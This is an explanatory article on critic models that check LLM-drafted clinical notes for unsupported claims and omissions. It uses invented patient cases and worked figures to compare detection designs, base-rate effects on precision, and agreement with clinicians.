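# Automated critic models that flag errors in clinical text written by language models

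## What a critic model checks, and why rare errors make flagging hard

A critic model is a language model, or another automated checker, that compares a draft with its source material and marks possible errors. In medicine, the drafts are mostly visit notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages. Many visit notes now come from ambient scribes, products that transcribe a consultation and use a language model to write it up. A clinician then reads, corrects and signs the draft. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a cardiology clinic that uses such a product, says the clinician remains fully responsible for the signed text and cites a rollout that covered more than 300,000 encounters in ten weeks. Health services don't have enough doctors to give every draft a second reading, which is the argument for having a machine do it.

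### A telephone call and its note

Here is an invented example. A woman of 58 telephones her general practitioner about a cough that began five days ago. She mentions that she takes ramipril, a blood pressure drug, at 2.5 mg a day, and that penicillin once brought her out in a rash. The doctor asks about fever and breathlessness, tells her that it sounds like a chest infection, prescribes doxycycline and asks her to ring back on Friday if she is no better. A minute later this draft is on the screen:

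> 58-year-old woman with a five-day cough. No fever or breathlessness. Takes ramipril 5 mg once daily. Chest clear on auscultation. Impression: lower respiratory tract infection. Plan: doxycycline, review Friday if no better.

The dose has doubled. Nobody listened to her chest, since the whole consultation took place by telephone. The penicillin allergy is missing.

Studies have found errors like each of these. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study with simulated medication histories, reports a 145 mg product recorded as 160 mg and a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known". In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that two of three commercial scribes included physical examinations in notes for telephone consultations.

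The wrong dose is hard for the doctor to spot because it looks just like a right one. Some machine errors are easy to see, as when the cardiology clinic's scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. "Ramipril 5 mg" offers no such clue, because 5 mg is an ordinary dose and appears where a dose should. Nor does "chest clear", which doctors write every day. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as evaluators in healthcare, warn of wrong conclusions delivered with "polished fluency and authoritative tone". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that the polish itself lowers a reader's guard, but found no study that had tested this directly.

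The omitted allergy is even harder to catch because the draft contains no wrong word. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes, notes that spotting an omission means recognising what is absent. Careful reading is a weak safeguard in any case. In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the erroneous ones on average.

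The generator is the language model that wrote the draft, and the critic is the model or checker that examines it. Many papers call the critic an "LLM judge". The source is the material the draft must agree with. Here it is the transcript of the call; for a discharge summary it would be the patient's record. A claim is one simple statement from the draft that a reader or a machine can check on its own. For example, "Takes ramipril 5 mg once daily" contains separate claims about the drug, the dose and the frequency. An unsupported claim, which most papers call a hallucination, is one that the source does not support. An omission is a clinically relevant fact that is in the source but missing from the draft. A flag is the critic's mark that a sentence or a whole note needs human attention.

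### Supported, true, important

Suppose a patient says they take 2.5 mg of ramipril, quoting the dose from an old box, and the draft note says 5 mg. The doctor then opens the patient's record and finds that a colleague raised the dose to 5 mg last month. A critic that sees only the transcript should flag the dose because it contradicts what the patient said, but the doctor should leave it unchanged because it is correct. If the draft had said 2.5 mg, it would have matched the transcript but been wrong, and comparing the two could not have revealed the error.

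Research on summarisation has long distinguished between whether the source supports a statement and whether the statement is true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) divides the names and other entities that a summary adds into those that are correct according to world knowledge and those that are not. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for errors in summaries, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless contains a hallucination, even though the statement is true. In medicine, true additions can still be risky. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), reports that participants in one workshop thought accurate statements from outside a system's intended scope were especially difficult to identify,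 and worried that these could still influence clinical decisions.

Support is also a matter of degree. The doctor on the telephone called it a chest infection and the draft has "lower respiratory tract infection", which no clinician would object to. It is less clear whether a critic should accept a diagnosis that nobody stated but that the symptoms suggest. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much a critic's results depend on that choice. They had a language model write notes for 100 consultations and checked them with two versions of a critic. One version flagged every claim that the transcript did not explicitly state. The other accepted paraphrases, generic names substituted for brand names, and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, such as a likely peptic ulcer from burning stomach pain and antacid use. It still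 had to flag drugs, doses, tests and procedures with no basis in the conversation, so the invented chest examination would still count as an error.

The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% according to the literal critic, 9.1% according to the lenient one, and 10.4% according to human annotators. Even if the literal critic had caught every claim the annotators objected to, roughly seven in ten of its flags would have been on claims they accepted. However, the lenient critic could also look things up in medical terminologies, so the change of definition does not by itself explain the whole drop. The lenient critic and the annotators could also have similar average rates while objecting to different claims. The study comes from Augnito, a documentation company that could benefit from a lenient standard. It still shows that an error rate means little without knowing how errors were counted.

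An error's importance is separate from whether the claim is supported or true. If the draft had said the cough had lasted six days instead of five, the claim would be unsupported and false, but it would have no consequences. The missing allergy could lead the next prescriber to choose amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The invented examination falls between these in importance, because a colleague who listens to the chest on Friday would compare the findings with a baseline that never existed. A critic that compares the draft with the source can determine only whether claims are supported. Checking whether they are true requires outside evidence, and assessing their importance requires clinical judgement, which a critic can attempt only if its designers give it a severity scale.

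### How often the errors occur

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. Its 18 experiments used 25 consultations each and produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

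Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and the doctors judged 84 of those (44%) major. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that the note left out, and 286 of those omissions (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be serious. But omissions were more frequent, so the average note had more major omissions (0.64) than major hallucinations (0.19).

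Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor, at the time. The study used mostly mock consultations and a single older model, GPT-4, and its pool of notes includes one set written by clinicians and one made deliberately bad. Results also varied widely between the experiments behind the average. One experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while one of the best produced three. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and the figure from Asgari and colleagues is the lowest. That figure is best read as the rate for a carefully tuned system when errors are counted fairly leniently.

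### What a flag is worth

Three quantities describe how well a critic flags. The detection rate is the share of real errors that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to a real error, and it is what the doctor at the screen experiences. Precision depends on how common errors are. If *p* is the share of items with an error, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

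precision = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

At an error rate of 1.47%, about 15 of every 1,000 note sentences contain an error. A critic that detects 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences would flag about 13 of those 15, along with 49 of the 985 correct sentences. About 21% of its 62 flags would be right, and if it catches serious and trivial errors equally well, fewer than one flag in ten would point to a serious error.

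The table varies the assumptions. Its detection and false-alarm rates are illustrative.

| What the critic flags | Share with an error | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1.47% | 90% | 5% | 21% |
| Sentences, perfect detection | 1.47% | 100% | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences, fewer false alarms | 1.47% | 90% | 1% | 57% |
| Sentences from a better generator | 0.4% | 90% | 5% | 7% |
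| Claims, at the annotators' rate in Vachhani and colleagues | 10.4% | 90% | 5% | 68% |
| Whole notes, one verdict each | 35% | 90% | 5% | 91% |

Detecting every error barely raises the critic's precision. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% nearly triples it, even though the critic still misses one error in ten. The row for a better generator uses the experiment with three hallucinations in 25 notes and assumes notes of average length. It shows that as the drafts improve, a smaller share of the same critic's flags point to real errors.

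The effect appears wherever errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models as detectors of invented references in scientific papers, assuming that about 2% of references are false. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the false references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones, which gives a precision of about 16% at that base rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% but wrongly flagged 16%, which lowers precision to about 10%, so people would have to check more flags for each false reference they found. The paper also found that rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate, the number that matters most here, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

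Rare errors appear to be less of a problem when a critic gives one verdict per note, as in the last row of the table. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences. If errors fell on sentences independently, about 35% of such notes would contain at least one. That is close to the 31.3% of deployed scribes' notes in which Fox and colleagues verified some kind of failure. At the 35% rate, a critic that still catches 90% of notes with errors and wrongly flags 5% of notes without them reaches 91% precision.

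But limiting false alarms to 5% of notes is far stricter than limiting them to 5% of sentences. A critic that wrongly flags one correct sentence in 20 will put at least one false flag on 77% of error-free notes. If the software marked every note with at least one flag, it would mark 85% of all notes, and only 40% of the marked notes would contain an error, compared with 35% of notes picked at random. To keep false alarms down to 5% of error-free notes, the critic could flag only about one correct sentence in 570. TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell* reports that 34% of the notes in live use were free of hallucinations before automatic correction, but this figure comes from the company's own detector, so an unknown share of the other 66% may be false alarms.

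Flagging whole notes gives doctors more to reread than flagging sentences, even though the note-level critic is more precise, because each flagged note leaves 29 sentences to search. Over 1,000 notes, the sentence-level critic, with 21% precision, sends doctors back to about 1,800 sentences. The note-level critic, with 91% precision, sends them back to about 350 notes, or 10,000 sentences. Sentence flags save work only if doctors keep checking them after finding that four in five are false alarms.

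The missing allergy fits neither scheme well. A flag on the whole note would not identify it, and the draft has no sentence for a narrower flag to mark. To find it, a critic has to check whether each fact in the transcript appears in the note. A transcript in the study by Asgari and colleagues had about 110 sentences, and 3.45% of them contained a fact omitted from the note. If a critic detected 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the other sentences, its precision would be 39%, with about five false flags per note. A 90% detection rate is also a generous assumption for omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight critic designs on single notes, and none flagged notes with an omission reliably more often than complete ones.

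## How the main designs of critic work

The number of errors a critic catches and the number of false alarms it raises depend on how it compares the draft with the source. The designs are easiest to tell apart when they all check the same sentence, so this section uses another invented case.

A 74-year-old man is admitted to hospital with pneumonia. He also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, and has taken warfarin, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting), for years. During his stay, the cardiologists replace it with apixaban, a newer anticoagulant. His record includes the entries below, in which INR is a blood test that shows how strongly warfarin is acting.

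> 2 March, admission note: Regular medicines: warfarin 3 mg once daily, bisoprolol 2.5 mg once daily.
>
> 5 March, cardiology: Stop warfarin. Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily once INR is below 2.
>
> 7 March, drug chart: Apixaban 5 mg given at 08:00 and 20:00.

The draft discharge summary, dated 9 March, includes the line "Atrial fibrillation, continued on warfarin." A general practitioner who relies on it may prescribe warfarin to a man who is already taking apixaban, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. A generator can easily make this mistake because the record lists warfarin, and that list was correct on 2 March.

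### One prompt for the whole draft

The simplest critic is a single prompt that contains the source, the draft and an instruction to find unsupported statements. The prompt in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) requires a verdict, a brief reason and the span of text at fault. For the warfarin draft, a correct response would mark "continued on warfarin" and give the cardiology entry as the reason, so the doctor could confirm the error in a few seconds.

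This design uses one model call per draft and needs a model that can take in the whole record at once. In that call, the model must separate the statements in the draft, find the entries that bear on each and work out which entry is the latest. The output shows none of these steps, so if the response is "no hallucinations", the doctor can't tell whether the model compared the warfarin statement with the entry of 5 March.

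Some critics return a score instead of marked text, which gives even less detail about the errors. A summary with 28 correct sentences and one dangerous one could reasonably earn four out of five for accuracy. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system that revises clinical summaries, uses one prompt to mark unsupported spans and a separate judge model to return scores. The span prompt forbids clinical knowledge and plausible inference, and treats the source as the only truth. This rule guards against accepting a statement because it sounds likely, as "continued on warfarin" does for a man with atrial fibrillation. But a critic that applied the rule strictly would also flag the correct statement "remains on an anticoagulant", because the record never states that apixaban is an anticoagulant. The literal critic that Vachhani and colleagues tested had the same problem.

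### Checking claim by claim

A claim-by-claim critic breaks the work into steps that a person can inspect. It splits the draft into claims, here "The patient has atrial fibrillation" and "The patient continued on warfarin until discharge". For each claim, it searches the record and retrieves a few passages. A model compares the claim with those passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed. If the search finds the entry of 5 March, the critic returns the warfarin claim as contradicted, with the entry attached.

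Splitting the text into claims can introduce errors before any checking starts. Suppose the splitter shortens the second claim to "The patient takes warfarin". The admission note supports that, so the critic marks the claim "supported", cites the note and misses the error. *MedScore* (2025), which evaluates how models split medical answers, has separate categories for claims that lose a condition or modifier from the original sentence, use vague pronouns or distort the meaning. The instructions for extracting claims in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) require each claim to make a single assertion, stand alone and carry a date. The date helps with the warfarin claim, because "The patient takes warfarin (2 March)" is clearly weak support for a statement about 9 March.

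Splitting too little causes a different error. If "has atrial fibrillation and continued on warfarin" is left as one claim, the checker may accept all of it because a passage confirms the atrial fibrillation. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this pattern repeatedly among its misclassified claims. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) treats merging as less serious. Its researchers inspected 50 sets of claims and found redundant splitting in 12, merged claims in eight and invented claims in three. They regard merging as a loss of detail, since a checker can still verify a merged claim if all its parts have support. But a critic also has to catch claims in which one part is wrong. The researchers consider the invented claims the most harmful, although their checker marked these as unsupported. A clinical critic that did the same would flag something the draft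 never stated.

Munnangi (2024), in *FactEHR*, evaluated language models on 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems and found that they varied substantially in how well they split the notes into facts. An error rate "per claim" therefore depends partly on the model that does the splitting, because one that produces more redundant claims from the correct sentences makes the same draft look more accurate.

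Retrieval is the other weak point. A man who has taken warfarin for years has dozens of entries that contain the word, including clinic letters, repeat prescriptions and INR results. A search for "continued on warfarin" may rank the drug chart of 7 March low because it mentions only apixaban. The cardiology entry does contain "warfarin", but so do dozens of others. If the critic retrieves five passages and the cardiology entry ranks sixth, the model that gives the verdict receives only entries that agree with the draft. *VeriFact* (2025), a checker for hospital summaries, can also retrieve an error from an old note after clinicians have corrected it in a newer one. When the search finds nothing relevant, the verdict is "not addressed", and the doctor gets a flag with no explanation of what is wrong.

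The extra steps make checking slower and more expensive. A note of 29 sentences, the average in the study by Asgari and colleagues, might contain 58 claims. If the critic uses one call to split each sentence and one to judge each claim, it makes 87 model calls instead of one. In return, the doctor gets a verdict on every claim and the evidence for it, including for claims that passed.

Finding omissions still requires the reverse check, from the record to the draft. If the draft had said only "Atrial fibrillation", every claim in it would have passed.

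### Entailment models

A critic can judge claims with an entailment model instead of a large language model. An entailment model is a smaller classifier trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first implies the second. For each pair, it produces scores for entailment, contradiction and "neutral" (neither), and a standard formula turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one. The table gives invented but realistic probabilities for the claim "The patient continued on warfarin until discharge".

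| Passage from the record | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March: regular medicines include warfarin | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 5 March: stop warfarin, start apixaban | 0.6% | 4.7% | 94.7% |
| 7 March: apixaban given twice | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.7% |

The classifier reads one passage at a time and cannot tell which is the latest, so the designers must choose how to combine the passages' scores. If the critic keeps the highest entailment score, the warfarin claim passes because the admission note supports it. If it keeps the highest contradiction score, it flags the claim, but it will also flag many true statements that older entries contradict. This could cause many false alarms in a long record, where drugs and diagnoses change.

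The last row shows a gap in the classifier's medical knowledge. A doctor who sees apixaban on the chart will immediately doubt that the patient is still taking warfarin, but a classifier trained on everyday English is unlikely to treat the two drugs as alternatives.

The choice of formula also matters. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used an entailment model to compare pieces of generated text. They left out the neutral score and computed

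P(contradiction) = exp(*z*<sub>c</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>e</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>c</sub>))

where *z*<sub>c</sub> and *z*<sub>e</sub> are the model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. Applied to the drug chart, this gives a 73% probability of contradiction for a passage that the three-way version rates as 99% neutral. That may do little harm when both texts cover the same subject, as theirs did. Most passages in a patient's record have nothing to do with any given claim, and there the formula would turn tiny differences into flags.

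Entailment models take little computing power to run. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tried one with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware without sending records elsewhere. They eventually chose GPT-3.5, a general language model, because its entailment judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

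### Consistency checks

All the designs described so far compare the draft with a source. A consistency check needs only the generator, which produces several answers to the same request. If the answers disagree, they are probably guesses.

SelfCheckGPT, from the time of GPT-3, is an early method that checks a text against other versions generated by the same model. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write short biographies of 238 people, and then 20 more versions of each. One variant of the method used a language model to check whether each extra version supported each sentence of the original. The sentence's score was the share of "no" answers. A biography of eight sentences therefore required 160 comparisons, in addition to the 20 extra texts. GPT-3's errors were also easy to find, since 73% of its 1,908 sentences contained something false, whereas Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations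 in 1.47% of the sentences in clinical notes.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures disagreement in meaning. To check a long text, they extract its claims, turn each claim into questions and have the model answer those several times. They put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so that differences in wording don't count. The entropy is then

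*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*, and the sum runs over all clusters. In the simplest version, *p*(*c*) is just the share of answers that fall in the cluster.

For the discharge summary, a suitable question is "Which anticoagulant did the patient take home?" Suppose seven of ten answers are apixaban, two are warfarin and one is "none".

| Cluster | Answers | *p*(*c*) | −*p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*) |
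|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| Warfarin | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| None | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The result is about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30. A critic with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the question, and the doctor would look up the drug.

The score measures how much the sampled answers to the question vary, and it doesn't depend on which answer the draft gives. A draft with "apixaban" would get the same 0.80 and the same flag, although it is right. SelfCheckGPT's method can distinguish the two drafts because it compares each draft's own statement with the samples. "Warfarin" would disagree with eight of the ten, and "apixaban" with three. Clustering can also raise the entropy by separating answers that name the same drug. "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily" implies "apixaban", but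 "apixaban" doesn't imply the dose, so a strict rule that requires implication in both directions puts them in separate clusters. If three of the seven apixaban answers included the dose, the split would be 4/3/2/1 and the entropy would be 1.28, although the number of answers naming each drug would be unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case, in which their method treated a full date and the year alone as different answers.

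Now suppose the hospital's software passes the admission note to the generator but leaves out the cardiology entry. All ten answers are "warfarin". They form one cluster with a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would produce the same score. Taking 100 samples would not help, because they would all repeat the error.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it reached an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy over wording. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. However, the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models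 made too few errors to study when they had them. A generator that drafts clinical notes always has a source to work from, so its remaining errors may be less random.

Newer models have made the problem worse, or at least more visible. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on seven non-medical question sets. Depending on the set, all samples fell in a single cluster for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations. With GPT-5.4, the standard measure scored an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, and it was within 0.02 of chance on four of the seven sets. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives one possible reason, that models tuned to follow instructions may produce answers with little variation in meaning even when they are uncertain.

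Some of those single clusters probably contained different answers. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity, without testing whether they implied each other. The set with the 99% figure consisted of financial summaries full of easily confused names. On that set, with GPT-5.4, a measure that keeps degrees of similarity scored 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the standard one. The coarse grouping seems to have lumped together answers that differed in a name or a figure, and a drug name is the same kind of detail. The team also tried using the probability that the model assigned to the words in each answer. This helped in many of the single-cluster cases, but between 21% and 56% of the questions with hallucinated answers in that group still looked more certain than the typical correctly answered question.

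Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, had two models answer 706 questions about radiology images 15 times each, and threw out the questions with high entropy. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions were left, and it still got about 79 of them wrong. In one of those wrong answers, GPT-4o confidently misdescribed a scan as "Noncontrast MRI", with an entropy of zero. Each question cost about $0.72, most of it for the 210 comparisons needed to sort 15 answers into clusters. Wienholt and colleagues consider that affordable for a single radiology question, but asking one question about each sentence of a 29-sentence note would cost about $21.

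### Combined designs

Several groups have combined these methods because each misses different errors. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, built CHECK, which pairs a clinical database with a statistical classifier. A language model judges separately whether the database entries support an answer and whether they contradict it. CHECK classes the answer as a fact if the model finds only support, and as a hallucination if it finds only contradiction. If the model finds both, CHECK records a judgement error, and if it finds neither, CHECK records a gap in the database's coverage.

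The classifier works without the database, using the probabilities that five language models assign to each word of the answer. Flat probabilities suggest guessing. Large differences between the models suggest that one gives a high probability to wording that the others give a low one, so comparing them can catch an error that a single model repeats every time. CHECK accepts or flags the answer when the database and the classifier agree, and sends it to a person when they disagree. If the database lacks the relevant information, the classifier gives a provisional verdict for a person to confirm.

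CHECK's best-known result, a drop in hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%, came from giving the model that wrote the answers better material to read, and it does not measure how many errors CHECK detects. The team wrote 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered all 1,500 three times. Hallucinations made up 31% of its answers when it saw only the trial's title, 3.6% when it saw the full registry record, and 0.3% when it saw a tidy summary of the trial.

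The same Llama model answered the questions, judged the answers and wrote most of the summaries. The summaries used to answer the questions were also the judge's database, so an error in a summary could pass into an answer and be marked as a fact. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the trial questions, but its labels came from that judge. Its training examples also combined mostly correct answers written from summaries with false ones written from titles, so it may have partly learned to tell which source an answer was written from. Three scientists checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. For the coverage gaps, human reviewers disagreed with the classifier on one of 20 answers, but these were the ten it rated most suspicious and the ten it rated least suspicious, where a classifier should do best.

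None of the tests used a patient's record, which is needed to check the warfarin sentence. A database of trials has no entry about this man, so it does not cover the claim. The classifier would then probably not flag the claim, since all five models are likely to treat warfarin as an ordinary drug for atrial fibrillation. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) criticises CHECK for relying on agreement between models instead of grounding in sources. That is unfair to the database half of CHECK but accurate when the database has no relevant entry. Replacing the trials with the patient's own record would fix this, but it would introduce the retrieval problems that claim-by-claim critics already have.

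Another way to combine critics is to give each one a single kind of error to look for. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in DAS, a system for stress-testing health chatbots. Its hallucination detector has seven checkers, for medical facts, citations, logic, context, safety, instructions and any other errors. A coordinating model always runs the fact and safety checkers and selects which of the others to run. The error in the warfarin sentence would fall to the context checker, which looks for details that an answer has distorted, invented or left out. The fact checker would find nothing wrong with warfarin for atrial fibrillation, so whether DAS caught the error could depend on whether the coordinator ran the context checker.

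On 260 test cases, about half of them with hallucinations, the detector was right 81.9% of the time. It caught 83.2% of the hallucinations, and 79.8% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about one good answer in five. If only one answer in ten contained an error, about 32% of its flags would be correct. The good and bad answers came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart. Agreement with physicians depended heavily on which model the design used. Pan and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The version built on GPT models scored 0.64, and a version built on Claude models scored 0.37.

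*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) reads real clinical notes and records whether each one documents any of six warning symptoms of bowel cancer or a family history of the disease. This is a simpler task than drafting, but every positive answer must quote evidence from the note, so a critic can check it. VERGE first looks for the quotation in the note, trying an exact match and then looser measures of overlap. A language model then judges whether the passage supports the finding for this patient and at this time. If a claim fails, another prompt proposes a correction, and checking and correction alternate for up to five rounds. Any claim still unresolved goes to a person.

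String matching catches invented quotations, but these were rare. Of 4,033 claims, VERGE sent 367 back for correction. Eight of these cited evidence that was not in the note, 13 cited no evidence and 46 had a weak match, while 222 failed the model's check on clinical meaning. In one of those 222, VERGE had marked abdominal pain as present and supported it with an accurate quotation about rectal bleeding. The warfarin error is of this type. "Warfarin 3 mg once daily" appears verbatim in the record, so it passes the string match. Only the model's check can catch the error, by detecting that a later entry overrides this one.

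VERGE also rechecks its negative answers by searching the note for signs of the symptom, and 189 of the 367 claims came from that search. This is in effect a check for omissions, which is possible because the designers fixed the list of seven findings in advance, whereas a discharge summary has no such list.

The checking raised precision from 0.764 to 0.849, and only 1.5% of claims went to a person. Recall, the share of real findings that VERGE recorded, stayed at about 0.70, so roughly 209 of the 702 findings in the notes were still missing. The changes corrected 98 answers but made 35 correct ones wrong. An older rule-based program with no language model matched VERGE's precision, at 0.846, but found fewer of the real symptoms (0.613). The team also tried to recover missed findings by reviewing negative answers with high entropy, a sign that the model was uncertain. Of 571 such answers,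 53 were real misses, but the review recovered only five of them and added 35 false findings, because high entropy mostly picked out notes that were already ambiguous. One clinician supplied all the labels, and a second might have judged some of VERGE's changes differently.

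## How closely critics agree with clinicians' labels

Researchers usually test a critic by having clinicians label the same claims and counting how often the critic agrees with them. The largest set of such labels described here comes from *VeriFact*, the checker for hospital summaries, for which three clinicians judged every claim.

### Three clinicians for every claim

The material came from 100 patients in MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, mostly from intensive care. Each patient's discharge summary includes a "brief hospital course", a doctor's account of what happened during the stay. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write another version from the patient's notes. They split both versions into sentences and, separately, into single claims, which gave them 13,290 items to check, 9,108 of them claims.

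*VeriFact* splits the patient's other notes in the same way and stores the pieces as facts. For each item, it searches for facts with similar meaning or wording, ranks them with a second model, and gives up to 50 to a judge, which is the same Llama model that wrote the summaries. The judge labels the item "supported" if the facts fully back it, "not supported" if they contradict it or back only part of it, and "not addressed" if they don't mention it.

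Twenty-five clinicians applied the same three labels, working from a searchable PDF of the same notes. They did not know whether a doctor or a model had written the text. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. Three clinicians labelled each item, and the majority set the reference label. In 478 cases, all three chose different labels. Two more clinicians then labelled the item and settled any disagreement in discussion with a third. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the final dataset of 13,070 items and the verdicts of nine judge models, so other teams can test a critic on the same labels.

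On the model-written summaries, the best configuration of *VeriFact* matched the reference label for 92.7% of sentences. On single claims, the system scored 88.8%, and the clinicians' highest agreement with each other was 88.5%. The preprint compares the 88.5% with the sentence result instead, and suggests that the system "exceeds the average clinician's ability" to check facts.

The clinicians' percentage also measures how often two clinicians agree with each other, while the system's measures how often it agrees with the majority of clinicians. When two clinicians agree and a third dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. So if *A* is the average agreement between pairs, a clinician matches the majority about (1 + *A*)/2 of the time.

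| Model-written summaries | Clinician with clinician | *VeriFact* with majority | Clinician with majority (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 94% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92% |

By this estimate, the system did worse than a typical clinician on claims and about as well on sentences. The estimate slightly overstates the clinicians' performance, because each clinician's own vote counts toward the majority. The system still performed in roughly the same range as the clinicians, which is impressive given how long the task took them.

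### How high agreement can hide missed errors

Most claims in a draft are correct, so overall agreement mainly measures how well a critic recognises correct claims. The table below compares three hypothetical critics on 1,000 claims, 70 of which the clinicians label unsupported. Gwet's AC1, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

| Invented critic | Unsupported claims caught (of 70) | Supported claims flagged (of 930) | Agreement | AC1 | Kappa |
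|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.92 | 0 |
| Flags few claims | 20 | 23 | 92.7% | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Flags more claims | 60 | 63 | 92.7% | 0.91 | 0.58 |

The critic that flags nothing has the highest agreement. The other two have equal agreement, although one catches three times as many errors as the other. AC1 differs little between the critics because its formula gives a low estimate of chance agreement when one label dominates. *VeriFact* reports agreement as AC1, with a best value of 0.92 on model-written sentences.

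*VeriFact* recognised supported items well but often confused the two negative labels, "not supported" and "not addressed". One of its best configurations never used "not addressed" for sentences in the model-written summaries, so it mislabelled every sentence that clinicians had put in that category. On sentences from the doctors' own summaries, which often include information missing from the available notes, exact agreement peaked at about 67%. Merging the two negative labels raised the peak to 78.5%. The distinction matters to doctors because a "not supported" sentence is often a mistake, while a "not addressed" one may be true but not yet recorded.

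The clinicians had trouble with the negative labels too. At least one of them chose "not supported" for 3,402 items, and on those items agreement between pairs was only 31% to 34%. Agreement is low partly because of how the researchers selected these items, since one dissenter among three is enough to bring it down to 33%. But given these figures and the 478 three-way splits, all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about 4% to 8% of the items. The reference labels are therefore least certain for unsupported claims, which are the ones a critic is meant to flag.

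A critic can agree with a clinician on most labels and still miss most errors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a critic that reads a drafted reply to a patient and picks from 59 error codes, such as ambiguous instructions or a lack of empathy. A physician coded 100 drafts using the same codes. Across all combinations of draft and code, the critic and the physician agreed 95.3% of the time. Yet the critic found only 30 of the physician's 102 errors, and 77% of the codes it assigned were wrong.

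The team then gave the critic up to five similar messages from the archive, with the replies that clinicians had sent. The detection rate rose from 29% to 58%, and precision from 23% to 44%. Old replies show how a clinic usually handles a request, which is information that a general model lacks. With them, the critic flagged 36 drafts instead of 43, although the physician had found errors in 57.

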